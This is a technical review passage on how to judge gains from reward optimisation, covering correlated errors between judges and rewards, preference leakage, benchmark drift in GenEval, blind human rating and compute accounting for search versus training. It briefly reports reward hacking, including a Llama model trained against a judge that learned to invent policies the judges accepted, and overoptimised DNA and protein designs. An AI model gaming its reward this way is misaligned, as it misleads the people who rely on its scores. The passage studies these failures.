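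A grader can also be more reliable if it solves the problem independently. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, one version of the reward came from a verifier that solved each math problem without first seeing the model's answer. The share of answers it passed stayed almost equal to the model's true accuracy. The model did not become more accurate, but the reward no longer showed a false improvement.

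### Comparing outputs with what users wrote

Personalised alignment tries to match a model's answers to an individual user's preferences. Reference answers for this rarely exist, so researchers often report how accurately a reward model ranks pairs of answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, to check whether better ranking leads to better text. It pairs abstracts of research papers with the titles their authors wrote. A reward model has to rank the author's own title above one that another author wrote for a similar abstract. The generator then writes a title, which the benchmark compares with the real one.

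The experiment used the reward models to guide generation one token at a time, adding the reward to the log probability of each likely next token. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one. The win rate is the share of titles that each reward model scored higher than the unguided model's titles.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate by its own reward model | ROUGE-1 |
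|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| The same, averaging the reward over tokens | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM, designed for token-by-token guidance | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRE, personalised | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| PReF, personalised | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| No guidance | | | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | | | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | | | 48.9 |

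Ranking accuracy is almost unrelated to title quality here. The first two reward models have nearly equal accuracy but differ by seven ROUGE points, while the first and fourth differ by 19 points in accuracy and have the same ROUGE score. GenARM's reward model preferred its own titles almost every time, although they were slightly less similar to the real titles than the unguided ones were. Across all methods and model sizes, ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 were weakly negatively correlated.

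In-context examples, placed in the prompt, beat every reward-guided method on models with at least 3 billion parameters. Rezk and colleagues report that retrieved examples led by 3 to 5 ROUGE-1 points, but the lead in their detailed results is 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.9 at 7 billion. The best reward-guided methods led by about 1.5 points on the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models.

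The comparison is limited because all the reward models for this benchmark were based on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so they did not improve as the generator grew. Larger ones might have done better. A good title can also share few words with the one the author chose. Even so, the reward models could not influence the real titles, and the comparison with those titles contradicts the models' near-perfect win rates.

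### A gain that another company's judge confirmed

Gains from optimising against a language-model judge can also show up when a different judge grades the result. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved the instructions of a research agent that searches a fixed set of documents and writes reports with citations. They used an optimiser called GEPA, in which a second model reads records of the agent's work, including the judges' comments, and rewrites the instructions. The agent, the rewriting model and the judges all came from OpenAI. Because judges can favour outputs from related models, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, grade 12 held-out tasks. Claude's scores rose by 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.069 for the OpenAI judges on the same tasks.

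Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain is larger under Claude. If scores varied as much on these tasks as in the main test, each gain would have a standard error of about 0.09. The main test is much stronger evidence that the gain carries over to new topics. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimisation, the average score from the OpenAI judges rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two more optimisation runs also produced clear gains. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The OpenAI judges agreed with those labels about 80% of the time, and Claude agreed at least as often.

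Factors other than the judges may also have inflated the gain. On the 24 tasks used to choose the best instructions, the gain was 0.202, about 2.6 times the gain on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to picking the best of several candidates with so few tasks and noisy judges. Nearly half the text of the instructions was also answers to training questions, which GEPA had written in. These answers did not seem to help, since the gain on the training questions was only 0.090.

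Unlike in the failures above, a wrong final answer sets the whole reward to zero, and the judges compare each claim with the page it cites. A confident tone or an invented rule does little to meet either requirement. The judges also gave separate feedback on broken links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims. When Lumer and colleagues replaced this feedback with a single number, an average gain of 0.075 on new topics became an average loss of 0.021, though they ran each version only twice.

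The optimisation was also far lighter. GEPA used 240 trial runs to produce seven sets of instructions and did not change the agent's weights, while the Llama model that learned to invent policies trained on more than a million graded answers. Lumer and colleagues did not vary the amount of optimisation, so their study can't show how much this mattered. But the gold score in Liu and colleagues' experiment rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, which suggests that the model needed long training to find a strategy that worked so well on the judges.

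## When is a judge independent enough to count as held out?

A held-out judge can still make the same mistakes as the optimised reward. How far readers can trust its score depends on how strongly the two sets of errors correlate and how well the judge measures quality.

### What shared errors do to a measured gain

In the normal model, quality and the reward's error have the same spread, so best-of-4 raises each by 0.73. Now add a judge whose error also has that spread and has correlation $\rho$ with the reward's error. Each point of reward error then brings $\rho$ points of judge error on average, and the judge's score rises by

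$$0.73 + 0.73\rho = \frac{1.029\,(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The gain measured by the judge is 0.73 for $\rho = 0$, 1.09 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.46 for $\rho = 1$, so the judge overstates the real gain by a factor of $1+\rho$. Averaging several judges with the same $\rho$ reduces the noise in the score but not the overstatement.

The correlation can also be negative, in which case the judge understates the gain. It may be negative for HPSv2 and PickScore on style, since HPSv2 favours bright, vivid images and PickScore favours dimmer, simpler ones.

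The model also gives a rough test of whether a gain is real. Let $R$ be the gain in reward and $J$ the gain in the judge's score. The reward gain is quality plus error, $R = \Delta q + \Delta e$, and the judge's is $J = \Delta q + \rho\,\Delta e$. Solving for quality gives

$$\Delta q = \frac{J - \rho R}{1-\rho}$$

so quality has risen only if $J/R$ is larger than $\rho$. Suppose the reward rises by 2.0 and the judge's score by 0.6. If $\rho$ is 0.2, quality has risen by 0.25. If it is 0.3, quality hasn't changed, and if it is 0.5, quality has fallen. A judge is independent enough for a particular claim if the claim holds for every plausible value of $\rho$.

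In practice this is only a sanity check, because it requires one point to mean the same amount of quality in both scores, which isn't true of real scores. A method that creates new kinds of output may also raise both errors together by more than one would expect from $\rho$ on ordinary outputs.

### Where the correlation comes from

A judge's errors can become linked to the reward's in several ways:

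- **Shared backbone.** Two reward models fine-tuned from the same network inherit its weaknesses.
- **Shared preference data.** HyperAlign trains partly on the Pick-a-Pic data, which also trained PickScore.
- **Distillation.** One model learns from another's answers or scores, as the small judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b did.
- **Same model family.** Versions of a model usually share training data and design.
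- **Use in tuning.** An unrelated judge stops being held out once researchers use its score to choose a guidance strength or a checkpoint.

The three most common image rewards are partly related:

| | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | BLIP | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | CLIP, ViT-H/14 |
| Prompts | DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | Written by the web app's users |
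| Training images | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Who chose | Trained annotators | Contractors | The users themselves |

HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward each use a separate set of preference labels. HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP backbone, and Wu and colleagues retrained only the later layers for HPSv2, so its earlier layers are unchanged from CLIP. ImageReward and PickScore are the least closely related pair, though all three judges were trained largely on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion.

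Even models with different origins can have the same blind spots. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave reward models an image with a correct and an incorrect caption and checked which caption scored higher. On a test of object positions, ImageReward was right 52.0% of the time, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, about what guessing would give. All three did much better at rejecting captions that mentioned something extra. All three scores can therefore rise while objects remain in the wrong places, although guessing doesn't inflate a score by itself.

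Preference training can even make a judge worse at telling whether an image matches its prompt. HPSv3 was trained from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but scored 85.9% on the same test, compared with 97.0% for the original model. Its accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 56.6% to 66.8%. The original model may therefore be the better choice for judging prompt match. Su and colleagues use these results to motivate their own reward model.

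### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model judges favour models that learned from them or from related models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate student model learned from each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate their own students. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The score is

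$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The table's last column converts the results into win rates for an evenly matched pair like this. Every student in the table is based on Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are the original sources of the training data or preferences.

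| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score | Win rate from own judge and other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% and 40% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% | 61% and 39% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

In the inheritance tests, one student was trained on the judge's answers, and a second student was trained on the first student's answers. The second student never saw the judge's own writing but kept most of the advantage. The "same series" judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the "different series" judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The "different series" judges are much weaker, so the low score of 2.8% may partly reflect a poorer ability to tell answers apart.

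Two judges with the same bias would get a score of zero, so a low score doesn't rule out bias. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another, even though each was judging its own students. That could mean that neither judge favoured its own students, or that the two have similar preferences.

Human labels give more direct evidence. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 disagreed with people 17.8 percentage points more often when they preferred the other answer than when they preferred that model's. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

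Much of the advantage seems to come from style. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%, and it fell to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students, but a small classifier trained on the answers told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is therefore a poor check for leakage.

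Most of these students copied whole answers, while reward alignment usually trains on scores or choices. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO training, the score was 5.2%. This setup is the closest match to the methods compared here, and the result is reassuring for light training. It is weaker evidence about long training against a judge. A Llama model trained that way learned to invent policies that stronger judges also accepted.

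### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers, compared the choices with trusted labels, and measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, each with two prompts. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies.

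Those three frontier models were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors tended to coincide. Frontier judges from different companies correlated about as strongly as three Gemini models did with one another (0.42 compared with 0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gehrmann reports a similar pattern for judging whether an article supports its summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on 73%.

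These figures describe right-or-wrong verdicts, while $\rho$ describes errors in scores, so the two are not interchangeable. In the normal model, two judges have a verdict correlation of 0.11 even when $\rho = 0$, because both tend to fail when two outputs are close in quality. A verdict correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.5. If that held for real judges, optimising against one and grading with another would overstate the gain by about half.

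Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

This gives about 3.5 effective votes for the ten open-weight judges, 2.2 for Kohli's nine and 1.4 for the three frontier models from different companies. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Across three datasets, the same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

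Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent, but the most independent panel isn't always the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

High benchmark accuracy is not enough either. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that a reward model's scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of models trained on its rewards.

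### An independent judge can still be wrong

GenEval shares no preference data or training labels with the common image rewards, but its scores have become less reliable as generators have improved. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight models. Three people checked each image against its prompt, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the results for GenEval's original prompts.

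| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

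GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly too high and Gemini far too low. It also scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people scored Bagel 5.4 points below. The gap in the human scores is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One cause is that GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench, so the image failed.

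FLUX.1-dev scored about 10 points lower on GenEval than it did with human judges. A method trained on GenEval could therefore gain at least that much without producing any more correct images, by making correct images look more like the detector's training photographs. Many papers report improvements of only 2 or 3 points.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, which splits each prompt into its parts and uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to answer a question about each one. The parts of "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" are the sheep, its colour, the pigs, their number and the action. The model gives a probability for each correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities measures how many parts the image matches, while the geometric mean is meant to show whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers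 the arithmetic mean.

If four parts of a prompt score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61, but a person would mark the image as wrong. This helps explain why Gemini scores 44.6 on whole prompts with Soft-TIFA but 31.0 with human raters. Soft-TIFA still ranks the eight models in almost the same order as people do, with only FLUX.1 out of place. It scores a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

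Soft-TIFA also seems less prone to benchmark drift. When Kamath and colleagues used three generations of Qwen's vision-language models as the judge, VQAScore lost more accuracy than Soft-TIFA on image generators released after the judge. They built both Soft-TIFA and the benchmark, and warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

Even a good judge stops being independent once it is used as a reward. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) train image generators with Soft-TIFA's scoring procedure and then measure the improvement on GenEval 2. None of the benchmark's prompts appear in the training set, but the judge is still not held out, because its scoring procedure was also the reward. One of their Flow-GRPO baselines uses the same reward, so comparing against it can still show which optimiser raises that reward more. They also use a second benchmark to measure overall quality.

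### Can PickScore still separate strong models?

In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with human preferences among nine image models and found a correlation of 0.917. Yu and Lu argue that PickScore no longer separates the best models. They scored 307,772 images from four strong generators, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. The generators' average rescaled PickScores ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907, while their GenEval 2 averages ranged from 0.734 to 0.829.

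The narrow range is weaker evidence than it looks, because PickScore has no natural unit. The standard deviation between images from one model was about 0.04 on PickScore and 0.16 on GenEval 2. The gap between the highest and lowest model averages was about 0.5 standard deviations on PickScore and 0.6 on GenEval 2, so by this measure PickScore separates the four models almost as well as GenEval 2 does. A narrow range needn't weaken GRPO training either, since GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation.

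More seriously, PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked two images from the same prompt in the same order only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. PickScore is therefore a poor guide to whether a strong model has followed a complicated prompt. It may still predict which image people would find more attractive, but this test didn't measure that.

### Training the judge on separate data

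Researchers can try to make the judge independent by training it and the reward on separate parts of a labelled dataset. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) does this for DNA design. Its method, DRAKES, trains a generator with gradients from a reward that predicts how strongly a DNA sequence activates genes in a type of human cell. The reward and the judge have the same architecture but were trained on data from different chromosomes.

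The paper also uses a classifier, trained on a different kind of lab measurement, that predicts whether the cell's machinery can reach the DNA. This access is normally necessary for the sequence to be active.

| Method | Activity predicted by the split-data judge | Share the separate classifier calls accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% |
| DRAKES without a KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% |
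| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% |

The split-data judge ranks DRAKES without a KL penalty first, with a score of 6.44, but the separate classifier ranks it below DRAKES with the penalty. The conflict is sharper for classifier guidance, a steering method, which shows a large gain under the split-data judge but produces no sequences that the separate classifier predicts to be accessible. The paper attributes the misleading 6.44 to overoptimisation and notes that the two parts of the dataset contain many similar sequences.

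Splitting the data removes only the errors that come from a particular training sample. Errors caused by the architecture or the lab method remain in both models. If these make up half of the error variance, $\rho$ is 0.5 even though the models share no training examples.

The judge in the paper's protein experiment is less independent of the reward, since it was trained on the full dataset, including all of the reward's training data. It rated 100% of the proteins from DRAKES without a KL penalty as stable, compared with 86.4% for full DRAKES. But a structure predictor predicted that only 34.1% would fold into the intended shape, compared with 91.8% for full DRAKES. In both experiments, a judge that measured something different from the reward revealed a problem that a near copy of the reward missed.

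### What blind human rating needs

Human ratings are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, but only if the study is well designed:

- **Blinding.** Raters don't know which method made which output, and the order is random.
- **The right options.** The choices include the base model and best-of-N. The human studies of HyperAlign and GRPO-Guard left out the base model.
- **One output per method.** Otherwise a method's supporters split their votes, as Flow-GRPO's did in the GDRO study.
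- **Typical outputs.** To compare generators, Xu and colleagues first picked the best of ten images from each one. This tests best-of-10 with a human selector, not the image a user would normally get.
- **Outside raters.** In that same comparison, the researchers did the ranking themselves.
- **Separate questions.** Kamath and colleagues asked about prompt match and image quality separately, so that an ugly but correct image could still pass.
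- **Training and checks.** Wu and colleagues' contractors ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and only 61% of applicants passed. Checkers then reviewed at least 10% of the work.

Models of similar quality are the hardest to compare. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Comparisons of alignment methods usually resemble the second case. If people prefer one method 55% of the time, a study needs about 800 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

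Extra votes on the same pair don't count as independent pairs. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues tested votes from their language-model judges and found a significant result in 79% of simulated tests when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

Human ratings can also fail in ways that a larger sample won't fix. Outside raters don't know what the prompt's writer had in mind. Like automatic judges, they miss repeated faces if they see one image at a time. They may also share the reward's errors, because people like them supplied its training data. If those annotators chose vivid images at a glance, new raters working as quickly may do the same.

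### What each kind of judge can establish

The table ranks judges by how strongly a gain in their score indicates better quality. For judges related to the reward, a fall in score is more informative than a rise. Errors they share with the reward push their scores up, so if the score falls anyway, quality has probably fallen too, unless the judge penalises the new style.

| Rank | Judge | What a gain can establish |
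|---|---|---|
| 1 | An answer key, a program's tests or a lab measurement | The outputs improved on the property measured, though perhaps not on others |
| 2 | Blind votes from new raters, with the base model among the choices | People like these raters prefer the outputs |
| 3 | An automatic judge with a different backbone, data and type of measurement, recently checked against people on similar outputs | Quality probably rose, by roughly the amount measured |
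| 4 | The same kind of judge without a recent check | The gain is not peculiar to the optimised reward, but the ranking of strong models may be wrong |
| 5 | An unrelated judge that also helped choose settings or checkpoints | The method can do well on this judge, but the size of the gain is probably too high |
| 6 | A judge that shares a backbone, model family or preference data with the reward | The gain extends slightly beyond the reward |
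| 7 | A copy of the reward trained on separate data | The gain doesn't depend on one particular training sample |
| 8 | The optimised reward itself | The optimiser works |

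## What must be counted for two methods to have equal compute?

Two methods can use equal compute when measured in one unit and very unequal compute in another, as the comparison of TReASURe with best-of-16 showed. Researchers usually count the generator's forward passes, but a method may also spend time on scoring, backward passes, training and tuning, and it needs enough memory to run.

### Steps, network evaluations and tokens

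One denoising step often takes two network evaluations. With classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make images follow their prompts, the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. A 64-step image then takes 128 evaluations. This factor of two cancels if every method uses the same guidance. It doesn't cancel for *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which needs four evaluations per step because it blends the predictions of a base model and a tuned model.

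Evaluations can also differ in how much compute they use. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) generates many quick drafts, chooses one, and finishes only that one at full quality. On most draft steps, it extrapolates the network's internal activations from earlier steps instead of computing them, so counting each of those steps as a full evaluation would overstate the compute used.

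Best-of-N can also divide a fixed number of evaluations in different ways. For example, 256 steps can produce four images at 64 steps each or eight at 32. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) found that, in tests on diffusion language models, more samples with fewer steps each generally did better. A best-of-N baseline that keeps the default number of steps may therefore be weaker than it could be with the same compute.

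For ordinary language models, the natural unit is the generated token, which takes about $2P$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a model with $P$ parameters. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use this to compare two ways of answering maths problems. Majority voting generates $S$ solutions and takes the most common answer. The alternative has the model write $V$ checks of each solution and picks the solution with the best average verdict. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost, measured in solutions, is

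$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

When each solution is checked 32 times and each check is twice as long as a solution, one checked solution takes as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. The checker matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it used about 16 times the compute. In Singhi and colleagues' full comparison, which also covers smaller numbers of checks, the checker used up to 8 times as much compute as majority voting.

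The formula is approximate. It sets $\lambda$ from the maximum allowed lengths, so shorter checks would use less compute, and it omits the compute needed to read the problem and the solution before each check.

### The budget of Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, give a budget simple enough to check by hand. Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP) starts images from many noise seeds, scores the current guess at each finished image, and drops the low scorers early. With 64 steps per image, the default schedule runs 8 seeds for 16 steps, 4 for the next 16, and 2 for the last 32:

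$$8\times16 + 4\times16 + 2\times32 = 256 = 4\times64$$

PSP therefore uses as many denoising steps as best-of-4 but considers twice as many seeds. *Navigating the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2025) had already used a shrinking population, going from 12 to 4 over 30 steps with the same 240 evaluations as a constant population of 8.

The step count leaves out the extra decoding and scoring. PSP has to decode each guess from the generator's compressed format into pixels before the reward model can score it. It decodes and scores 8 guesses at the first cut, 4 at the next, and 2 images at the end, for a total of 14. Best-of-4 needs only 4. Guimarães and Perona measured what this costs on one H200 GPU, with ImageReward as the reward:

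| Generator | Best-of-4 | PSP | Best-of-8 | Memory, best-of-4 | Memory, PSP | Memory, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.65 s | 2.99 s | 4.70 s | 4.29 GiB | 5.30 GiB | 5.31 GiB |
| SDXL | 12.48 s | 13.74 s | 23.90 s | 8.28 GiB | 13.27 GiB | 10.79 GiB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.97 s | 37.59 s | 71.71 s | 29.85 GiB | 34.85 GiB | 33.86 GiB |

PSP takes 13% longer than best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% longer on SDXL and less than 5% longer on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The percentage falls because larger generators have slower denoising steps but use the same reward model. PSP's extra time grows less than fivefold from the smallest generator to the largest, while best-of-4's time grows almost fourteenfold.

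Whether this overhead could change a result depends on how many more images best-of-n could generate in that time. Going from best-of-4 to best-of-8 on SDXL adds 11.42 seconds, or about 2.9 seconds per image, so PSP's extra 1.26 seconds is enough time to generate less than half an image. With the same total time as PSP, best-of-4 would become roughly best-of-4.4 on SDXL, best-of-4.7 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and best-of-4.2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Matching steps is therefore a fair approximation here, and a stricter comparison can use best-of-5.

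A slower reward model would change this. Suppose a large vision-language model takes one second to score each image. On SDXL, PSP would take about 28 seconds, enough time for best-of-N to generate and score almost seven images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PSP would take about 17 seconds, enough for best-of-10. PSP can't do better than the best of its eight seeds under the reward, so it would normally lose to best-of-10 even if it never dropped a good seed.

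### Reward calls can cost more than generation

PSP scores images at only two intermediate points, while other searches score candidates at every step. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for DNA sequences, on the same task as DRAKES. At each step, it proposes several ways to continue a partial sequence, completes each one, scores the completed sequences, and picks a continuation with probability weighted by reward.

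The reported details are enough to recalculate the evaluation counts. The cheaper version considers 9 continuations per step, which takes one evaluation to propose them all and one to complete each, or 10 in total. A single sequence runs for 105 steps, then splits into four copies for the remaining 23, so the total is $105\times10 + 23\times4\times10 = 1{,}970$ evaluations. Best-of-15, at 128 steps per sequence, uses almost as many, $15\times128 = 1{,}920$.

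| | Wu, Zhu and colleagues' method | Best-of-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Network evaluations per output | 1,970 | 1,920 |
| Sequences scored per output | 1,777 | 15 |
| Time for 640 outputs | 327.8 s | 97.8 s |

Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out that best-of-N could have drawn about 50 sequences, instead of 15, in the time their method took. In the main comparison for the version of their method that uses the most compute, they instead matched best-of-N by time, which gave it 732 sequences. Matching by number of evaluations would have given it only 424, making it a much weaker baseline.

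"Reward calls" is ambiguous because a call can mean one scored sequence or one batch of them. For those 640 outputs, the method scored more than 1.1 million sequences in 1,290 batches. That is 1,777 calls per output if each sequence counts as a call, but about two if each batch does.

Computing one score can take more than one forward pass. By default, the reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) draws 32 samples with 10 denoising steps each to score one answer. Comparing images in pairs also raises the count. For 100 candidates, comparing every pair takes 4,950 calls, whereas Rawal and colleagues need about 150 because they score each image separately and compare only the better ones.

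Scoring time can also change the ranking of methods. Rawal and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the reward. They found that a tree search did slightly better than best-of-N when both used 4,000 evaluations, but worse when both ran for the same time. Scoring time is probably not the only reason, because the gap at equal time was no smaller on any of their three benchmarks when they switched to a 14-billion-parameter generator, which should have reduced scoring's share of the time.

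Some scoring doesn't use a GPU, so a budget in GPU-hours would leave it out. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates 85 to 110 GPU-hours for its experiments on maths and programming, plus 250 to 400 CPU-hours to run the generated programs against tests.

### Backward passes and floating-point operations

Gradient guidance requires a backward pass through the reward model, the decoder and, in most versions, the generator. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so a guided step takes about three times as much as an ordinary one. Counting only forward passes leaves out two thirds of that computation. It also leaves out the memory needed to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

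FLOPs put forward and backward passes, and generators and reward models of different sizes, on one scale. This makes them the best unit for comparing search with a small generator to a single sample from a large one, which can't be done with step counts. But the total depends on which operations are counted. When Guimarães and Perona plot reward against FLOPs, they multiply the number of steps by the FLOPs of one generator pass. PSP and best-of-4 therefore have identical totals, and the extra decoding and scoring are again left out.

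Reported FLOPs may also assume an optimization that the experiments did not use. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses two checking models that differ only in their last 4 of 28 layers. Its compute estimate assumes that they share the other 24, which reduces their combined size from 14 billion parameters to 8 billion, but the experiments ran them separately. The result is a reasonable estimate of the compute an efficient version would use, but it does not measure what the experiments used.

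Manujith and colleagues convert time to operations instead. They report that aligning SDXL once took about 336 GPU-hours, or $1.887\times10^{20}$ operations. They calculated the operation count from the hours by assuming that the GPUs ran at half their maximum speed, so it adds no information beyond the hours.

### Seconds and memory

Wall-clock time includes everything that happens during a run, even delays that no operation count covers. For example, Rawal and colleagues' method moves draft data between GPU and CPU memory, and their timings include these transfers.

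Running time depends on the batch size and the number of GPUs, as well as on the hardware and the code. Rawal and colleagues used one GPU for generation and another for scoring, so a limit of 300 seconds per prompt reserves 600 GPU-seconds. All their methods had the same two GPUs, so the comparison is fair for someone with that setup. On a single GPU, generation and scoring would have to share memory and run one after the other.

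Peak memory depends even more on implementation. PSP used more memory than best-of-8 on SDXL, although both start with eight seeds. Guimarães and Perona attribute the high figure to SDXL's relatively large decoder, which they had already set to decode images one at a time. Either method could use less memory by processing seeds in smaller batches. PSP would have to store its partial images until it could compare their scores, but these take up very little memory compared with the network. Smaller batches usually make the run longer, so a memory figure is of little use without the time measured at the same batch size.

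### When training pays for itself

Training is paid for once, while search adds a cost to every image. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the cost of training, $c_{\text{search}}$ the cost of one output with search, and $c_{\text{trained}}$ the cost of one output from the trained model. Training becomes cheaper after

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

outputs. Manujith and colleagues' 336 GPU-hours are about 1.2 million GPU-seconds. Best-of-4 on SDXL takes 12.48 seconds, so a single image takes about 3.1 seconds and search adds about 9.4. Dividing gives roughly 130,000 images.

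This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because Manujith and colleagues trained on A100 GPUs, while the best-of-4 time was measured on the newer H200. If an H200 is two to three times as fast, the same training would take 110 to 170 hours, and the break-even point would fall to between 43,000 and 65,000 images. A popular service could generate that many in a day, though a hobbyist might never do so.

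The answer also varies enormously between methods. HyperAlign's training would pay for itself against best-of-20 after only about 150 images.

The formula compares compute and is valid only if both options produce equally good outputs and the reward stays the same. A new reward requires another training run, while a search can switch to it immediately. The formula also leaves out what each option needed beforehand. Manujith and colleagues trained with DPO on existing human preferences, whereas best-of-4 needs an already trained reward model.

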